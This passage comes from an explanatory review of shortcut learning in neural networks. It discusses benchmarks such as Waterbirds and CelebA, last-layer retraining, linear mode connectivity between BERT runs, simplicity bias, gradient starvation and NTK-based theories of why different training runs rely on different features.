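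A study of random seeds would be cleanest if it fixed the number of training steps in advance and used the same settings for every run. Reporting each run's accuracy at several checkpoints would then show how much of the spread between runs depends on when training stops.

### How good a measure is worst-group accuracy?

A model can misclassify waterbirds on land because it relies on the background or because it cannot recognise the bird. In the control experiment with the backgrounds removed, the standard model still got about 14% of its worst group wrong on the 95% version, which shows that failure to recognise the bird is common.

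Liu and colleagues treat that control's score, 85.6%, as a ceiling. Five of the ten methods they compared with their own exceed it on the 95% version, and they suggest that these methods may be overfitted to the benchmark. Years of tuning on the same test set could well have this effect, but class balance could also explain some of the excess. The control used standard training, and fewer than a quarter of the training birds are waterbirds. Methods that balance the groups also balance the two types of bird, which should improve accuracy on waterbirds whatever the background. The control's score is therefore not a strict ceiling, and a fairer control would balance the classes too.

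A contrastive test measures reliance on the background more directly. Zhang and colleagues replaced each bird's background with four others and counted a model as correct on that bird only if it was right every time. For models trained on 10% of the data, some methods with similar worst-group accuracy differed much more on this test. A model trained on a random subset scored 52.3% on worst-group accuracy and 57.6% on the contrastive test, while one trained on a subset chosen to cover the range of images as evenly as possible scored 57.5% and 72.6%. But like HANS, such a test needs separate results for each label, because a model that always answered "landbird" would score 78% if the test had the same mix of birds as the ordinary test set.

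The contrastive design would also suit a comparison of seeds. Researchers can paste the same bird onto any number of scenes, so they can estimate each run's reliance on the background far more precisely than 642 images allow. They can't do the same with CelebA. Its training set has 1,387 blond men out of about 163,000 people, and its test set has 180, so one image changes the group's accuracy by more than half a point. The chance limit at 80% accuracy is 3.0 points. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on the full set, JTT scored 80.7 ± 1.2, and a combination of JTT with their own method scored 83.8 ± 2.1. Both spreads are below the limit, and real differences of a point or two between runs would be hard to detect.

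CelebA also differs from Waterbirds, where each background is strong evidence for one label. In CelebA, being a man is very strong evidence against blond hair, but being a woman is poor evidence for it, because women without blond hair are the largest group in training, with 71,629 images.

Given such differences, the benchmarks are unlikely to always agree about which methods work, and this can be checked using Liu and colleagues' tables. In SpuCo Dogs, the task is to classify dogs as small or big, with indoor and outdoor scenes as the shortcut. Like ordinary Waterbirds, it has a 95% correlation between label and shortcut. The rank correlation between worst-group scores on SpuCo Dogs and ordinary Waterbirds is 0.68 across the nine comparison methods with results on both. Between the two versions of Waterbirds, it is only 0.05 across the ten methods with results on both.

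JTT beat standard training by 21.5 points on ordinary Waterbirds but was 4.1 points worse on SpuCo Dogs, so a conclusion about a method can depend heavily on the benchmark. Retraining only the last layer gave the highest score on the 95% version of Waterbirds, 89.7%, but 48.2% on the 100% version, where only standard training did worse. With so few methods these correlations are imprecise, and noise in the scores lowers them somewhat, but gaps of 20 to 40 points are far too large to come from differences between seeds. A method that removes a shortcut when the training data contain exceptions to it may have little effect when they contain none. Liu and colleagues' standard runs also differed most when there were no exceptions.

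## Do runs that rely on different features also differ inside?

Retraining only the last layer gave the best score on ordinary Waterbirds in Liu and colleagues' comparison, which suggests that a model that relies on the background has still learned to recognise the birds. The earlier layers of a classifier turn an image or sentence into a list of numbers called activations, and the last layer multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results to produce a score. Two runs could rely on different features because their earlier layers extract different ones, or because their last layers weigh the same features differently, like the models with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) in the first section. If runs differ only in the last layer, retraining that layer on a small amount of balanced data should be enough to correct any of them.

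### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether models that follow a shortcut also contain the core feature. Their procedure, Deep Feature Reweighting, has five steps:

1. Train the whole network in the usual way, on data that contain the shortcut.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
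3. Draw a small balanced set of labelled examples, with equal numbers from every combination of label and shortcut. The main experiments drew it from the validation set. On Waterbirds, where the smallest validation groups have 133 images, it can contain 532.
4. Record the activations that the frozen layers produce for these examples, which are 2,048 numbers per image in a ResNet-50.
5. Fit a new last layer to them by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Repeat this for ten random balanced sets and average the resulting weights.

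The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after retraining. The image models are ResNet-50 and the text models are BERT.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 74.9 ± 2.4 | 92.9 ± 0.2 |
| CelebA, hair colour | gender | 46.9 ± 2.8 | 88.3 ± 1.1 |
| MNLI | negation words | 65.9 ± 0.3 | 74.7 ± 0.7 |
| CivilComments (toxic or not) | mention of a group, such as a religion | 55.6 ± 0.6 | 70.1 ± 0.8 |

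The earlier layers did not change, so the information that produced the 18-point gain on Waterbirds must already have been in the network. Average accuracy, weighted by the group sizes in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected when a model stops using a background that usually matches the label.

The spread on Waterbirds also fell, from 2.4 points to 0.2. This would fit with runs differing mainly in their last layers. But independent errors could produce a spread of up to 1.7 points at the original accuracy, so there may have been little real variation to remove.

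In a second experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues tested models trained on Waterbirds, without retraining them, on the same birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% for a model trained on the 95% version, and from 38.4% to 94% for one trained without exceptions. A model trained only on birds against grey did barely better, at 95.5%. So even the model trained with no birds on the wrong background could recognise birds well. Liu and colleagues got a low score after retraining on their own version without exceptions. That is compatible with this result if the images they used for retraining had no exceptions either, because retraining on such images would not lower the weight on the background.

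The model trained on grey backgrounds scored only 75.2% on ordinary test images, about the same as the model trained on the 95% version. The grey-background model could not have learned the shortcut, so its errors must have another cause, such as the unfamiliar clutter around the bird. Some of the errors that ordinary models make on conflict examples may have the same cause.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a model's score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The two-weight model, which adds a core term to a shortcut term, is therefore a reasonable rough description of how these networks combine core and shortcut features.

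### Did training on the task produce the core feature?

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used the same procedure to compare training methods. On Waterbirds, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and GroupDRO reached 90.6%. After last-layer retraining, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%. GroupDRO had therefore mostly improved the last layer rather than the features. On the other image and text datasets, too, no method designed for robustness improved on standard training by more than 1 to 2 points once both had new last layers.

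Training time and settings also seem to affect shortcut reliance mainly through the last layer. For several methods, worst-group accuracy fell late in training, but retraining the last layer restored it. On CelebA, training without weight decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest after it. Two runs stopped at different times could therefore score very differently while containing similar information about the core feature.

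However, a control experiment limits what Waterbirds can show about learning. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, left its earlier layers unchanged, and fitted a new last layer to the balanced Waterbirds images. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they first trained the earlier layers on Waterbirds. Most of the features needed to recognise the birds therefore came from pretraining. Runs fine-tuned from the same checkpoint all inherit those features, so it is not surprising that they share them. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights did not give competitive results on Waterbirds.

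Kirichenko and colleagues trained some networks from random weights on images split into two halves. The top half showed a simple shortcut, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half showed the core feature, which was a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the top half and scored 0% on the worst conflict group. When both halves showed digits, the networks could still reach 99% on that group with a new last layer.

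That figure needs a baseline, because even a network that has never seen the core feature may have activations that carry some information about it. A network trained only on the top halves reached 92.5% after the same retraining. Training on the full images therefore added some information about the bottom digit, but far less than the jump from 0% to 99% suggests. For clothes and vehicles, training on the full images gave no clear improvement over the baseline, which was only 61.4% for vehicles. When exceptions made up 1% or 5% of the training data, retrained accuracy exceeded the baseline for all three kinds of image, so a few exceptions were enough for the networks to learn the core feature.

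Retraining the last layer also only partly reduces the preference for texture. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer to an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, using images whose original textures had been replaced with those of paintings. Its shape share rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training every layer on such images raises it to 81.4%, so much of the preference for texture must lie in the earlier layers. The retraining experiment in *Predicting is not Understanding* suggests that much of the variation between runs on Camelyon17 lies there too.

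In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data. They agreed that it can raise worst-group accuracy, but found that the retrained models were still susceptible to spurious correlations. A new last layer can reduce the weight on a shortcut only to the extent that the earlier layers represent the shortcut and the core feature separately.

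### Easy features look more alike across runs

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found cases in which networks did not keep the feature they ignored. They trained small networks on lists of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each list carried an easy feature, which a weighted sum can extract. The other half carried a hard feature based on exclusive-or, which depends on a combination of inputs and cannot be read from any single one. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of examples, and they varied the easy feature's match rate from 50% to 100%.

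The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label in only 80% of examples. Hermann and Lampinen could decode the easy feature fairly well from the last hidden layer even when it did not predict the label, but they could decode the hard feature reliably only from networks that used it. Nonlinear decoders did little better, so retraining the last layer could not have made the other networks use the hard feature reliably.

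This result probably differs from the Waterbirds one because pretraining had already made the birds easy to recognise, whereas the exclusive-or feature had to be learned from scratch. Whether runs differ in their features or only in how they weigh them may therefore depend on how much of the core feature the model had learned before training on the task.

Hermann and Lampinen also measured how similar activations were between runs. For each network, they calculated how different its activations were for every pair of inputs. They then correlated one network's differences with another's. A correlation of 1 would mean that inputs with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other.

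The average correlation between networks was 0.624 for image classifiers trained to recognise shapes. It was 0.408 for classifiers trained on texture, the harder task in these images, well below the 0.619 for two untrained networks. With the lists of ones and zeros, networks that could use a perfectly predictive easy feature also resembled each other much more than networks that had to use the hard one.

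Two runs that both recognise texture can have quite different activations, because there are more ways to compute a hard feature than an easy one. So low similarity between two runs is not enough to show that one relies on a shortcut and the other does not.

### Straight lines between models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared weights instead of activations. They used McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models. If w_A and w_B are the complete lists of weights of two models, linear interpolation produces a series of models between them:

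w(α) = α × w_A + (1 − α) × w_B, for α between 0 and 1.

At α = 0.5, every weight is the average of the corresponding weights in A and B. The researchers computed the loss L of these intermediate models in steps of one tenth, on 512 MNLI examples. The barrier height is the furthest that the loss rises above a straight line between the losses of the two original models:

barrier height = max over α of [L(w(α)) − α × L(w_A) − (1 − α) × L(w_B)].

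Barrier height can miss a rise in the middle of the path. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.50, 0.40, 0.48, 0.40 and 0.50. It never exceeds 0.50, so the barrier height is 0, even though a bump of 0.08 separates the two low points. Juneja and colleagues therefore introduced the convexity gap, the largest barrier height on any stretch of the line between A and B, which is 0.08 in this example.

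A basin is a region of weight space whose models can be joined by straight lines without a rise in loss. Juneja and colleagues define it with a tolerance ε, so that the loss of any weighted average of models in the basin exceeds the same weighted average of their losses by at most ε. The convexity gap between any two of these models is then at most ε.

Two models can share a basin and still use different features. In the two-weight model with two perfect predictors, the loss stays constant along the line from (2, 1) to (1, 2), so the convexity gap is 0, but the models at the two endpoints disagree on every conflict example.

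### Two clusters of BERT models

Juneja and colleagues interpolated between the five best and the five worst models on the lexical-overlap pairs and found barriers in the ordinary MNLI loss. Models within each group of five were much better connected. They then computed the convexity gap for every pair of the 100 models and applied spectral clustering, which groups items by their pairwise distances. This produced clusters of 88 and 12 models.

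They describe the smaller cluster as relying on word overlap and the larger as aware of syntax. The larger cluster did better on lexical-overlap conflict pairs but tended to do worse on constituent pairs, where a clause of the premise becomes the hypothesis. This error may reflect some grammatical knowledge, because a model must recognise clauses before it can wrongly assume that every clause is true.

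However, the labels describe tendencies, not strict rules. In constituent pairs, too, every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, so a model that strictly followed word overlap would also fail on them. Perhaps the models in the smaller cluster respond to single words such as "if" or "unless", which they could do without using grammar. Success on subsequence pairs matched the clusters less clearly.

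Juneja and colleagues repeated the analysis with 100 BERT models trained on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. The stress test, PAWS-QQP, contains questions with rearranged words. Both scores are F1, which combines the share of duplicates that a model finds with the share of its "duplicate" answers that are correct. The table gives means and standard deviations across models.

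| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.4 ± 0.2 | 83.9 ± 0.2 |
| HANS lexical-overlap conflict pairs, accuracy | 30.1 ± 11.0 | 9.6 ± 3.3 |
| QQP, F1 | 87.9 ± 0.1 | 87.2 ± 0.2 |
| PAWS-QQP, F1 | 43.6 ± 0.5 | 42.4 ± 0.4 |

The 20-point gap on HANS is large, but with clusters of 88 and 12 models, it implies that cluster membership accounts for only about 29% of the variance in accuracy. The standard deviation is 11 points within the larger cluster, compared with 12 points across all 100 models. Runs can therefore share a basin and still differ greatly in how much they rely on word overlap.

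A model's position relative to the two clusters is more informative than its cluster membership alone. The correlation between position and HANS accuracy had an absolute value of 0.65 when the researchers computed the loss on only 256 examples, and it was stronger with 512, so position accounts for at least 42% of the variance in accuracy. Models near the boundary of the larger cluster behaved slightly more like those in the smaller one.

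### Are the clusters about shortcuts or general quality?

The clusters also differ in ordinary accuracy on MNLI, a caveat that Juneja and colleagues discuss at length. The half-point gap is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger cluster. Judging by the rounded figures, the best model in the smaller cluster scored about 84.2%, so a developer who kept only runs above that level would have avoided this cluster. Underspecification requires models to perform equivalently in distribution, and the models in these two clusters do not quite meet that condition.

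Juneja and colleagues argue that the MNLI clusters still reflect syntax more than general quality. All 12 models in the smaller cluster scored at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean on HANS, but the best of them scored only 1 standard deviation below that cluster's mean on MNLI. Accuracy on constituent pairs also fell as MNLI accuracy rose, which general quality would not explain. They warn that the link between clusters and ordinary accuracy is less certain because they measured both the convexity gaps and ordinary accuracy on the same validation set.

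The QQP results are stronger evidence that the models form clusters than that the clusters are connected with shortcuts. On QQP, even the best model in the smaller cluster scored five standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean. On PAWS-QQP, however, the clusters differ by only 1.2 points, and their scores overlap. Juneja and colleagues accept that the errors PAWS-QQP tests for may not be what separates these models.

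On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 models was an outlier. That model did better than the others on sentences from unfamiliar sources, but a single model is weak evidence.

### Sharpness, training time and pretraining

Another possible explanation for the barriers is that models with poor HANS accuracy lie in narrower valleys of the loss. Juneja and colleagues tested this by measuring sharpness, the largest relative rise in loss that tiny changes to the weights can cause. Sharpness predicted HANS accuracy poorly, and much less well than cluster membership did. Clustering models by the plain distance between their weights also predicted behaviour well, so the barriers themselves may not be essential.

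The less robust models also did not simply need more training. On QQP, the researchers measured models' distance from the centre of each cluster during fine-tuning. Some models near the boundary of the smaller cluster drifted towards the larger one, but models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. This suggests that a developer could sometimes predict a run's cluster before training ends, though on QQP the cluster is a poor predictor of shortcut use.

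Models fine-tuned from RoBERTa, which was pretrained differently from BERT, formed no clear clusters, even though the barriers between them were about as large as those between the BERT models. They also did better on lexical-overlap conflict pairs. Training BERT's output layer first, with the rest frozen, reduced the convexity gaps and also removed the strong clusters. The two separate basins therefore depend on the model and training method, and other runs can vary without them.

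### Which layers differ?

Barriers are measured between complete sets of weights, so they do not show where in the network two models diverge. To find out, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, stitched models together. They joined the early layers of one of the 100 BERT models to the later layers of another and measured accuracy on MNLI. If accuracy stays high, the later layers can use what the other model's early layers produce.

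The comparison used the ten best and ten worst models on the lexical-overlap pairs, which gave 190 combinations. Joining models from the same group barely reduced accuracy at any depth. Joining a good model to a bad one also barely reduced accuracy when the join came early, but accuracy dropped markedly when more than 75% of the layers came from the first model. BERT-base has 12 layers, so the two groups seem to diverge mainly in the last three.

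Brown and colleagues also used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the statistical structure of two sets of activations without regard to accuracy. It separated the groups at the same depth. They write that CKA was higher between the groups than within them, but they presumably mean that dissimilarity was higher, since by their own definition a higher CKA means greater similarity.

These results fall between the two possibilities at the start of this section. The models' early layers supply interchangeable information, but the models differ in more than their output-layer weights. A more direct test would be to retrain only the output layer of each of the 100 models on balanced sentence pairs and check whether the 12-point spread disappears.

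Choosing extreme models also makes the division look cleaner than it is. The two clusters probably overlap in HANS accuracy, although Brown and colleagues call a split by HANS accuracy essentially equivalent to a split by basin. No model in the smaller cluster scored above about 16% on HANS, and if scores in the larger cluster are roughly normally distributed, eight or nine of its 88 models would also score below that.

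### Barriers and curved paths in image models

Earlier research found that image classifiers fine-tuned from one checkpoint were linearly connected. Juneja and colleagues, who review this research, suggest that image classifiers may depend more on local textures, whereas syntax applies to a whole sentence at once. Image classifiers trained from scratch have barriers between them, but many of these disappear when researchers reorder one network's neurons to match the other's. Reordering rearranges the weights without changing what the network computes, so a barrier between two image runs may have nothing to do with the features they use.

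*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) connects barriers with features more directly. The researchers call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance unaffected. A model that ignores backgrounds and one that depends on them are therefore dissimilar. They argue that if a barrier between two models remains after allowing for reordered neurons, the models must be mechanistically dissimilar. Dissimilar models can still lack such a barrier, as the two-weight model shows.

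In one experiment, researchers made a version of CIFAR-10 in which each image had a small box whose position indicated the label. They trained some ResNet-18 models on images with the box and others on images without it. Randomising the box's position greatly reduced the accuracy of the models trained with it and had no effect on the others. The researchers found no straight line between the two kinds of model without a loss barrier, even after reordering neurons, but easily found curved paths of low loss. The experiment shows that reliance on a shortcut can produce a barrier. It doesn't show that a change of seed alone can, because the two kinds of model were trained on different data.

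Curved paths seem to be common. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) found them between two independently trained copies of an image generator and between two of a small CLIP-type model. They built each path by moving a few layers at a time towards the other model and retraining after each move. They tested whether the loss stayed low along each path but didn't test whether reliance on a shortcut changed.

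Juneja and colleagues connected a BERT model that did well on the lexical-overlap pairs to one that did badly, using a curved path along which the MNLI loss was nearly constant. The loss on the HANS pairs peaked between the two models. Models that rely heavily on word overlap therefore exist throughout this region of low MNLI loss, but ordinary training can still reach models that rely on it less.

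## Why do networks prefer simple shortcuts, and why do runs still differ?

Identically trained runs sometimes all use the same shortcut, as they would if networks always relied on the simplest feature that predicts the label. None of McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models got more than 4% of the passive pairs in HANS right. But on pairs with subject and object swapped, the same models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Simplicity bias seems to explain why all the models failed on passives, but not why they varied so much on swapped pairs. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit MNLI about equally well, which explains the variation but not the shared failure.

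### Evidence for a shared preference

A rule based on colour separates white swans from bears, except for polar bears, while one based on shape is almost always right but needs a more complicated boundary between the classes. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce an exact measure of a feature's simplicity, the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that classifies as well as the feature allows.

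Each example in one of their artificial datasets is a list of 50 numbers, any one of which is enough to predict the label perfectly. The first is a linear feature, positive in one class and negative in the other, so a single cut separates the classes. Each of the other 49 falls into five bands that alternate between the classes, so separating the classes takes four cuts.

To find out which features a network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. When they shuffled the linear feature, performance fell to chance for every type of network they tried. Shuffling all the complex features at once had no effect on the predictions, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could still learn the complex features. When the researchers removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100%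 accuracy.

Images gave the same result. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard classifiers relied only on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

Networks still preferred the simple feature when it was less predictive. In another dataset, the linear feature allowed only 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features, now with seven bands, allowed 100%. Networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, and shuffling the linear feature reduced their accuracy to chance. The reported spread for each accuracy is at most 0.3 points, so there is no sign that any run found the more predictive features. The networks fit at least 98% of the training examples, presumably by memorising many of those that the linear feature can't classify correctly, as in Puli and colleagues'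 experiment.

Shah and colleagues also combined independently trained networks into ensembles, and the ensembles still ignored the complex features. If some networks had relied on those features, shuffling the features should have affected the combined prediction.

They prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1. The first coordinate equals y, so a single threshold on it separates the classes. The second is 0 when y = −1 and randomly +1 or −1 when y = +1, so separating the classes with it takes two thresholds. The remaining coordinates are noise. With a probability that approaches 1 as the number of coordinates d grows, training leaves the weights on the second coordinate smaller than those on the first by a factor of roughly √d.

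At the start of training, the average update to a weight is roughly proportional to the average of y times the weight's input coordinate. This average is 1 for the first coordinate but 0 for the second, where the positive examples with +1 cancel those with −1. A network can use the second coordinate only by combining several hidden units, and by the time it could do so, it has already fitted the data using the first.

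In these datasets, the simplest feature is much simpler than the rest, and runs agree. The results don't show whether runs would still agree if the features were closer in simplicity.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested features that people can name. They trained networks on drawings of simple shapes, and in each training set several properties matched the label perfectly. For example, every image in class 1 might show a small red square. They then tested the networks on all the other combinations. If a network labels a small blue triangle as class 1, it has followed size, and other labels would indicate colour or shape. With three classes, a network that relies entirely on colour scores 100% when colour defines the right answer and 33.3% when any other property does.

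Researchers trained a plain feedforward network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, each with ten random initialisations. The feedforward network and the transformer relied only on colour, while the ResNet relied mainly on colour but also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The feedforward network varied slightly more between runs on the faces, but the order stayed the same.

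None of the three labelled properties fully explained how the networks classified the faces, so the networks probably also used a cue that the researchers had not labelled. Runs could differ in how much they used that cue without this test showing it.

### Why are simple solutions easier to reach?

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order in which networks prefer cues by how complex the cues are. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Nobody can calculate it exactly, so they used the number of weights in the smallest ResNet that could learn a cue with less than 1% training error. This was about 1,200 for colour, 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape. For orientation, even 273,000 weights were not enough. This ranking matches the ResNet's order of preference.

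Earlier theory connects complexity with probability. If someone draws a network's weights at random, the probability p(f) that it computes a function f has an approximate upper limit,

p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the complexity of f, and a and b are constants. Complex functions are therefore rare among random networks. Because this is a statement about probability, it leaves room for runs to differ. If two cues were about equally complex, the limit would give no reason to expect one rather than the other. But it is only an upper limit, and it applies to randomly drawn weights, so extending it to trained networks takes a further argument.

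Scimeca and colleagues provide some evidence for that step. They first trained networks to use one cue by giving them data in which only that cue matched the label. They then moved the weights a set distance in a random direction and retrained the networks on the ambiguous data. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large moves. Networks that had used shape, scale or orientation kept their cue after a small move but increasingly switched to colour after larger ones.

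The starting weights can determine which cue a network uses, even when colour is available. Ordinary random starting weights nearly always lead to colour because training reaches colour solutions from a much larger region of possible starting weights. The sizes of these regions do not perfectly match the preferences, since the ResNet relied more on scale than on shape even though shape had the larger region.

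### Predictivity and availability

Simplicity is only one property that makes a feature easy to use. A network might need equally simple rules to detect a large background and a small bird, but the background fills more of the image. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues separate two quantities that earlier work often mixed together. Predictivity is how well a feature alone predicts the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input.

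For a feature with value z, whose sign indicates the class, they define

predictivity ρ = probability that the sign of z matches the label.

Amplification and nesting control how available a feature is. Amplification multiplies the feature by a constant before adding it to the input, which is like making an object larger or repeating it. Nesting first passes the feature through layers of a random network, so the classifier has to undo a more complicated transformation.

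A good classifier should make some use of a shortcut if the shortcut adds information, as in the structural failures described in the first section. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure only the excess:

shortcut bias = reliance of the trained model − reliance of the optimal classifier.

Reliance is +1 for a model that decides by the shortcut alone and −1 for one that decides by the core feature alone. It is measured by applying the model to a grid of 900 combinations of the two feature values and comparing its answers with those expected from each feature alone.

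In one set of experiments on artificial data, the core feature always had a predictivity of 0.9. When the shortcut was equally predictive but more available, the networks relied on it more. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they did so even if it was less predictive. The bias toward the shortcut was larger in deeper networks, and larger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones.

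The researchers then drew the two features as a coloured circle and a coloured square and varied their sizes. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable guide to the label. This could help explain why classifiers use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

Hermann and colleagues report averages over ten runs, which can hide differences between runs. Suppose the optimal classifier relies equally on both features. An average bias of 0.5 could then mean that all ten runs had a bias of 0.5, or that five followed only the shortcut and five weighed the features correctly. A developer's choice of run would matter a great deal in the second case but not in the first.

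### Gradient starvation

An available feature's early lead slows the learning of other features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for this effect. In the case it analyzes, one feature appears in every example of a class and another appears in only some. As the network learns the frequent feature, the gradient for the rarer one shrinks, so the network learns it more slowly.

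The logistic loss shows how. If m is the score multiplied by the correct label, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to

1 / (1 + exp(m)).

This is 0.5 when m = 0, before the network has learned anything, and falls to about 0.047 at m = 3 and 0.007 at m = 5. Once a shortcut alone raises m to 3, the example contributes only about a tenth of its original push towards the core feature, and at 5 about one seventy-fifth. The core feature is as informative as before, but the network already classifies the example correctly, so training on it changes the network little.

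In an example from *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two classes of points on a plane using both their horizontal and vertical positions. When the researchers moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training did not change this, nor did weight decay, dropout or a different optimisation method.

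This shows that a small change can determine whether a network learns a second feature, although the two networks had different training data and so weren't identically trained. Gradient starvation makes runs more alike when one feature has a large advantage in every run. But if the features are closely matched, chance may determine which one leads early, and starvation can then make that lead last, so the runs may differ.

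### Does the core feature catch up?

If the training data contain exceptions to the shortcut, a network can still come to rely on a core feature that it learns slowly at first. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studied this with features computed from lists of +1s and −1s. One type, parity, is the product of a fixed set of entries and becomes much harder to learn as the set grows. The core feature always gave the label, while the shortcut was a simpler function that agreed with the label most of the time.

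The researchers gave the network a continuous supply of new examples and measured how long it took to learn the core feature, repeating most conditions 30 times. Simpler shortcuts caused longer delays. Raising the share of examples in which the shortcut agreed with the core feature had little effect up to a threshold, beyond which the delay increased sharply. Even at 99% agreement, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. With a limited training set, however, the delay led to worse performance.

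The network represented the two features in largely separate groups of hidden units, and the shortcut's group remained after the network learned the core feature. This separation helps explain why retraining the last layer works so well on Waterbirds.

Qiu and colleagues also found that a network can learn the shortcut and the core feature at the same time, rather than the shortcut first. This happened with a second type of function, in which learning the easier parts helps with learning the harder ones.

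### A proof that nearly every run uses the shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyze one such competition mathematically. Each input has d entries of +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or of the first two entries, so it is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. The third entry is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a share λ of examples. The network has two layers, and ordinary training changes both.

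Training goes through three stages:

1. In some hidden units, the initial weight on the shortcut has the wrong sign. Training corrects all of these very quickly.
2. The weights on both features grow by compounding, like money earning interest. The shortcut's weights soon pull far ahead, because the constant push that starts their growth is larger by a factor of about √d.
3. The shortcut fits most examples so well that it suppresses further growth of the core feature, as gradient starvation would predict.

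If λ is small enough, the final network gets almost every agreeing example right and almost every conflict example wrong. This happens with probability at least 1 − d^(−C), for a constant C, over the initial weights and the training examples. The theorem therefore predicts a nearly identical failure in every run. Some of the randomness disappears in the first stage, when runs that began with different signs in different units soon reach the same alignment throughout.

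The theorem requires λ to shrink towards zero as d grows. In simulations with larger fixed values of λ, some hidden units learned the core feature later in training. To estimate when it would overtake the shortcut, LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a simplified network with a single representative unit. If w₀ is its initial weight on the core feature, the crossing time is about

τ = ln(√γ / w₀) / R, where γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ) and R = 2λ(1 − λ)γ.

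Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, counted from when the shortcut reaches a stable weight. If w₀ = 0.001, the core feature overtakes the shortcut at a time of about 18 when 10% of examples conflict, and about 84 when 1% do. If w₀ is ten times smaller, this takes about 6 longer in the first case and 25 longer in the second.

This formula predicts that runs will differ, because w₀ depends on the seed. Suppose that ln w₀ has a mean of ln 0.001 and a standard deviation of 1 across runs, and that 1% of examples conflict. The crossing time then has a standard deviation of 11. The core feature has overtaken the shortcut in half of the runs if training stops at time 84, and in about 98% if it stops at 106. The same procedure could therefore produce very different or very similar models, depending only on how long training lasts.

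The prediction is tentative because LaBonte and Muthukumar do not prove it for a full network, and a network with many units would average out much of the variation in w₀.

### Shortcuts in the neural tangent kernel

Another theory describes how training on one example changes the network's output on another. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures the size of this effect for every pair of examples. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output across the data that training learns independently of one another. In the simplest case, the remaining error in pattern i after time t is

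initial error × exp(−η λᵢ t),

where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is the pattern's eigenvalue. (This λ has nothing to do with the share of conflict examples above.) Patterns with larger eigenvalues are learned faster.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows that when shortcuts divide the data into clusters of unequal size, the larger clusters produce the larger eigenvalues. The proof covers linear networks, and the paper reports similar results in nonlinear ones. On Waterbirds, for example, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues depended mainly on the background.

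Large clusters can also keep more influence after training has finished. Take two clusters at right angles to each other, each at distance 1 from the origin, and let v be the variance within them. The final weight on the direction of a cluster that contains a share π of the data has magnitude

π / (v + π).

With shares of 90% and 10% and a variance of 0.5, the weights are about 0.64 and 0.17. With a variance of 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.91. So unequal numbers of examples distort the final classifier only when the examples within each cluster vary enough.

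Lim and colleagues conclude that the preference for a wide margin, which Puli and colleagues emphasised, is not the only major cause of shortcut learning.

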